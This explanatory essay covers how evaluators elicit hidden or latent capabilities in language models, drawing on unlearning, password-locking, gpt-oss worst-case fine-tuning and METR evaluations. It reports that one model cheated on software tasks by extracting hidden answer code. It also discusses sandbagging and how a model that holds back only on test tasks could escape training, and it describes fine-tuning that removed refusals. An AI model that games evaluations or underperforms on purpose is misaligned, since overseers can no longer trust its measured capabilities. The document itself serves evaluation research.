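Deeb and Roger tested three methods for making a model unlearn facts, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and answers to MMLU questions. After each unlearning run, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. On facts it had learned in pre-training, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. The methods had therefore mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

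The 88% figure slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, an 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the model would have recovered about 79% of the original's accuracy above chance.

The test also depends on the facts being independent. If every person in the example had been born in the 1930s, retraining on 80 of them would help with the other 20 even in a model that had never heard of any of them. Deeb and Roger checked for this using randomly generated names and birth years. They retrained a model that had never learned these birthdays, and did the same with one that had learned them and then learned to hide them:

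| Model | Accuracy on birthdays left out of the retraining |
|---|---|
| Never learned the birthdays | At most 31.2% |
| Learned the birthdays, then hid them | 83%, up from 35% before retraining |

This is the most convincing comparison in the literature on hidden knowledge, because the retraining data couldn't have supplied the answers and the comparison includes a control model that lacked them. The 31.2% is slightly above chance, but it is the highest of several noisy scores from different training settings, and picking the highest pushes the figure up.

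The main exception also involved the invented birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning, then applied the three ordinary unlearning methods. Retraining recovered the birthdays after one method, but recovery stayed below 35% after the other two. They suspect that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pre-training. But failing to recover facts doesn't prove that they are gone. A method that hid each fact separately might also pass the test, because retraining on some facts would then not help recover the others.

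Deeb and Roger had no model that had never learned the real facts. Some questions about these facts may be easier to guess after practice on similar ones, as O'Brien and colleagues' 405 guessable questions suggest. Researchers could use a filtered model as the missing control, retraining it on the same 628 facts and counting how many of the other 157 it got right.

The test is also hard to apply to skills because, unlike birth years, they aren't independent of each other. Someone who learns to write one kind of program becomes better at writing others. If a model improves at sorting lists after training on text searches, it may have recovered an old skill or learned a new one that covers both. Deeb and Roger name coding as a capability their test can't handle for this reason.

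### Skills chosen because the models had them

Artificial locks may also be easier to undo than ordinary models' failures to use what they have learned. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern on a task that involved applying simple functions in sequence. They compared small models locked by fine-tuning with others locked from the start of training. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to recover, though still not many.

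A more serious difference is that a locked model has been trained extensively to use its hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained it to give strong answers whenever the password appeared, and for most tasks those answers came from a model they had first improved at the task. They point out that such a skill may be more prominent in the model than one that nobody has ever drawn out. One demonstration may therefore be enough to bring back the hidden skill even if it would not draw out a skill the model had rarely used.

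The choice of problems makes this difference larger. For the coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-4 could solve, and dropped the competition problems partly because many were too hard for the model they meant to lock. Hiding a skill that the model clearly has makes sense, but it again introduces task selection bias, because the results then show how well fine-tuning recovers skills that were strong to begin with.

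Filtering studies make a similar choice, because a filter can only remove knowledge that the unfiltered model would have gained. O'Brien and colleagues included extra scientific text late in training and trained their unfiltered model until it passed 50% on the test. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They trained on educational web pages because even their largest model did poorly on medical questions without them.

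Together these experiments cover abilities that are strong but hidden and knowledge that is mostly absent. Researchers could study the disputed cases in between by password-locking a skill that the original model shows only occasionally. The success rate with the password would measure how much of the skill there was to unlock. If fine-tuning without the password raised the success rate well above that level, unlocking alone would not explain the extra gain, which might come from greater reliability or a new method.

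## Elicitation gaps in dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers testing a new model for dangerous capabilities don't know its true ability in advance, whereas researchers studying a password-locked model do. A low score may mean that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, or that the testers failed to elicit its best work. Safety decisions depend on an upper limit on what the model could do, but a successful attempt establishes only a lower limit. Measured elicitation gaps range from almost nothing to the whole distance between zero and an expert's score, depending heavily on the tasks.

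### From a threat to a score

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It first tested whether an attacker could make the model dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests, which went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI defined the threat. Its safety framework rates a model as "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.
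2. The testers chose tasks to stand in for the threat. Most were harmless in themselves, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol.
3. They tried to get the model's best performance by removing its refusals, giving it a web browser and training it further.
4. They compared its scores with those of human experts. On the protocol questions, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%.
5. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided whether the model had reached the High level.

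The elicitation gap depends on how well the testers do the third step. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, so its score didn't measure what it could do. The fine-tuned version scored above the experts' rough baseline of 20%.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for capability elicitation. Testers improve their prompts and tools on one set of tasks, then score the model on another, so that they don't tailor their methods to the test. This works well only if the practice tasks are about as hard for the model as the test tasks. The score should reflect what the model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, partly because other people may later fine-tune or modify it.

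Scores can also be too high. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

### Early measurements

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converts the benefits of many techniques into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a model's score as much as the technique does. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute,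 so the gain was more than 20.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, but the figure for a single technique could vary enormously between benchmarks:

| Technique | Largest gain | Gain on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on examples, then RLHF) | Over 3,900, on following instructions | None on many language benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, with majority voting | Over 2,000, on two mathematics benchmarks | Over 6 on two science and technology benchmarks |
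| Retrieving similar text | Over 43, on one set of next-word predictions | Lower |

An evaluator who tested InstructGPT's training only on the benchmarks where it brought no gain would have found no elicitation gap. Task selection probably also biases some estimates upward. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took many of their scores from the papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers introducing a technique have good reason to feature tasks on which it works. Davidson and colleagues say they don't have high confidence in the individual estimates.

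Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, not counting labor. They suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

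METR (2024) tried to estimate how large such a margin should be by testing agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. According to PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4*, an AI-written summary, OpenAI's own post-training had raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's attempts to raise it further with better prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

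This suggests that outsiders may struggle to improve a model much once its developer has tuned it well. But METR describes the tasks as "moderately easy", and easy tasks leave less room for improvement. The study can't show whether the same or greater effort would have enabled the model to do harder and more dangerous tasks.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Wallace and colleagues made a much more serious attempt. They played the role of an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing power, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own RL methods.

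Researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions from many sources. They also had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into real laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The model's scores rose on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser, so much of it came from unlocking abilities the model already had. The browser is a mixed case because it also supplies facts the model may lack. The model remained below the expert baseline at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Choosing the most common of several answers didn't help on the multiple-choice test where they tried it.

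For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges from school, university and uncategorized competitions, and held back the professional challenges for the final test. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions didn't help either. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

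Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They got that figure by extending a fitted curve, which is risky because a small number of attempts can't distinguish challenges the model can never solve from ones it solves once in 300 tries. If 30% of the challenges are beyond the model, it will never reach 75%. Whether 367 attempts are too many depends on the threat. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, while failures on a live system are likely to attract attention.

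The hardest tests were five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues treat poor performance here as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills. But many of the failures they describe were more ordinary, such as misjudging time limits, making mistakes with tools and giving up too early. The researchers used fairly simple agent software and acknowledge that a more elaborate set-up might help. The scores therefore show that the models couldn't do these tasks under the conditions tested, but not how much the results would change with better software.

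OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models, so this comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger.

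The conclusion is well supported for an attacker using 2025 methods, but less so as a permanent limit, because the weights remain public while methods improve. OpenAI had also cut some of the biology-related text in pre-training by about half. The team saw no sign that this had weakened the model, but they accept that restoring the removed documents might help an attacker.

### Reading a zero, and reading a gain

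An elicitation method that works well on tasks a model solves about half the time may have almost no visible effect on tasks it almost never solves. Suppose testers develop a prompt that raises the success rate on their practice tasks from 30% to 60%, which multiplies the odds of success by 3.5. They then use it on 20 dangerous tasks, each of which the model normally solves once in 10,000 attempts. If the prompt multiplies those odds by 3.5 too, the success rate rises to about one in 2,900. With ten attempts at each task, the testers still have a 93% chance of seeing no successes. They might well report that the model lacks the ability even with a prompt known to work.

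Training has the same problem. An evaluator who stopped the experiment with the invented programming language early would have recorded a score of zero. Partial credit and easier versions of the problem eventually helped on such tasks, but different methods work on tasks the model can already partly solve, so testers also need to practice on tasks where it scores zero.

The opposite mistake is to treat every gain from fine-tuning as a capability the model had all along. Wallace and colleagues' training data included questions about practical laboratory knowledge written with Gryphon Scientific, which also helped write two of the biology tests. If the model improved on those tests, it may have done so partly by learning the material during training. In earlier experiments on hidden skills, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration also sometimes improved models that had no hidden skill. Giving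 the same training to a model known to lack the skill would help show whether the training taught the skill or revealed it.

This hardly mattered for OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI wanted to know what an attacker could get the model to do, and an attacker doesn't care whether the model already had the ability.

### Who could close the gap

Two hypothetical open-weight models both score 0% on a test of dangerous laboratory skills. Model A has the skill but refuses to use it or uses it badly, and $200 of fine-tuning on public examples brings its score to 60%. Model B lacks the skill, and getting it to 60% takes $2 million and thousands of examples written by experts.

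| Who has the models | Can they get 60% from A? | Can they get 60% from B? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with $200 and public data | Yes | No |
| A group with $2 million and expert help | Yes | Yes |
| One person, after that group publishes its version of B | Yes | Yes |

The difference between unlocking and instilling matters a great deal for the lone attacker. If the two models' developers know only that both scored zero, they will greatly underestimate the danger from A. For the well-funded group, the difference is mainly one of price, and it matters only if the group can't afford $2 million. Once someone publishes a trained version of B, others can use it without paying for the training. This is a realistic concern, as people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

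The distinction between eliciting and instilling is also only a rough guide to how hard an ability is to obtain. A model might lack one short fact that an attacker can easily look up, such as the length of a lorn. Supplying it would count as instilling but would take almost no effort. A model might also have a skill that nobody knows an easy way to bring out. To assess risk, evaluators should therefore report what it took to reach a score, including the money, data and expertise, whether or not they can say where the ability came from.

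### Does a low score limit the risk?

If the concern is misuse, a low score is reassuring when the testers were at least as capable as the people they worry about. OpenAI's team had better training methods than almost any criminal group, so its failure to reach the High level is good evidence that such a group would have failed too. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and add restrictions if necessary, but no developer can withdraw weights it has published.

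This reasoning doesn't help if the model performs below its ability during the test, which is called sandbagging when deliberate. Developers commonly address this by prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. They argue that most causes of poor performance, such as refusals, appear on many kinds of request, so this training should remove them. They then need a separate argument that the model isn't selectively underperforming on a few important tasks.

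That argument is reasonable for refusals but much weaker for a skill that no known prompt brings out. In *The Elicitation Game*, for example, only fine-tuning recovered the coding ability hidden by the more robust locking method.

Fine-tuning on a specific capability can stop a model from holding back, because holding back during training lowers its reward. But this only works if the model holds back on the training tasks. Suppose evaluators write ten dangerous tasks, choose five at random for training and test on the other five, and the model holds back on only one of the ten. Half the time that task will be in the test set, so training will never directly penalize the behavior.

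Human demonstrations may teach a model a worse method than one it already has. The same problem arose when researchers trained password-locked models on a weaker model's solutions. RL can avoid this, but only if the model sometimes tries its better method.

Evaluators could choose training tasks that are very close to the test tasks. Training would then be more likely to stop the model from holding back, but also more likely to teach it the skill, so evaluators could overestimate what it could do before training. Overestimating is the safer error for someone who wants an upper limit, although it can make a harmless model look dangerous. It is a worse error for someone who wants to know what users could get from the model without training it.

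Fine-tuning generally supports a stronger claim than prompting, and developers of open-weight models have little excuse for skipping it. Neither can prove that no better method exists, so METR also looks for other evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and that OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. Such evidence is useful, but it relies on the written reasoning being informative and the company's answers being accurate.

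### What companies have promised

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for analyzing and evaluating risk was 17%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 39% in that area.

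These scores cover much more than elicitation, and they measure what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. This matters for elicitation gaps because if a model scores 40% and better elicitation might add ten points, the company needs to know whether 50% would be acceptable. Stelling and colleagues say thresholds should include safety margins, since dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

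The frameworks are starting to matter legally. Companies can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear. A company that promised only "appropriate" elicitation would be hard to fine for doing too little, so a useful commitment would specify the attacker's budget, the tools and whether the tests include fine-tuning.

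### Academic studies of weaker models

Academic researchers usually have less money and access than developers, and often test models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It used an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI to compare the models in these papers with the most capable public model at the time of each evaluation.

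The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. But most papers don't give the evaluation date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those studies may simply have been done more carefully, but the larger figure clearly depends a good deal on the estimated dates.

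Few papers reported how much effort went into getting good performance from the models. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet by the audit's corrected estimate, 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader could easily take the failure of a weak model without tools or reasoning as proof that AI can't do the task.

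Small losses can compound. If nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the model version, each independently reduce performance by 5%, only 63% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example of a larger drop, in which a software score falls to about 12% of its best value, but some of their factors also include a change of model, and the choices may partly offset one another.

The audit measures how far behind the tested models were. It doesn't show that any paper's conclusion was wrong, because a better model might have failed too. Still, it is a reason to give little weight to academic reports that a model failed a dangerous-capability test, unless they describe the elicitation in detail. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the UK AI Security Institute treats individual benchmark results as snapshots and puts more weight on the trend across models and elicitation methods.

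### When the tests run out

Evaluators of the strongest models now have too few hard tasks. In METR's November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models are rapidly improving in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

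By definition, this measure depends on tasks that models solve some of the time, so it becomes very imprecise when they solve nearly everything. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the tasks behind the original measure had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

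Adding harder tasks can change the estimated trend as well as its precision. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a new pool of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, raising the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says the change shows why it is important to define which tasks the measure should represent.

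Long tasks are also expensive. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Without such tasks, there are no longer any low scores that a developer can use to show that its model is safe.

The November 2026 tests also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

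These results could reflect a real weakness or an elicitation gap, and it is hard to find out which. RL has helped most in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. One step of RL in the invented-language experiment used 768 attempts. If a METR researcher needed half an hour to judge each proposed evaluation, a step of that size would take 384 hours to grade, so testers can't easily use RL to find out how well a model could do.
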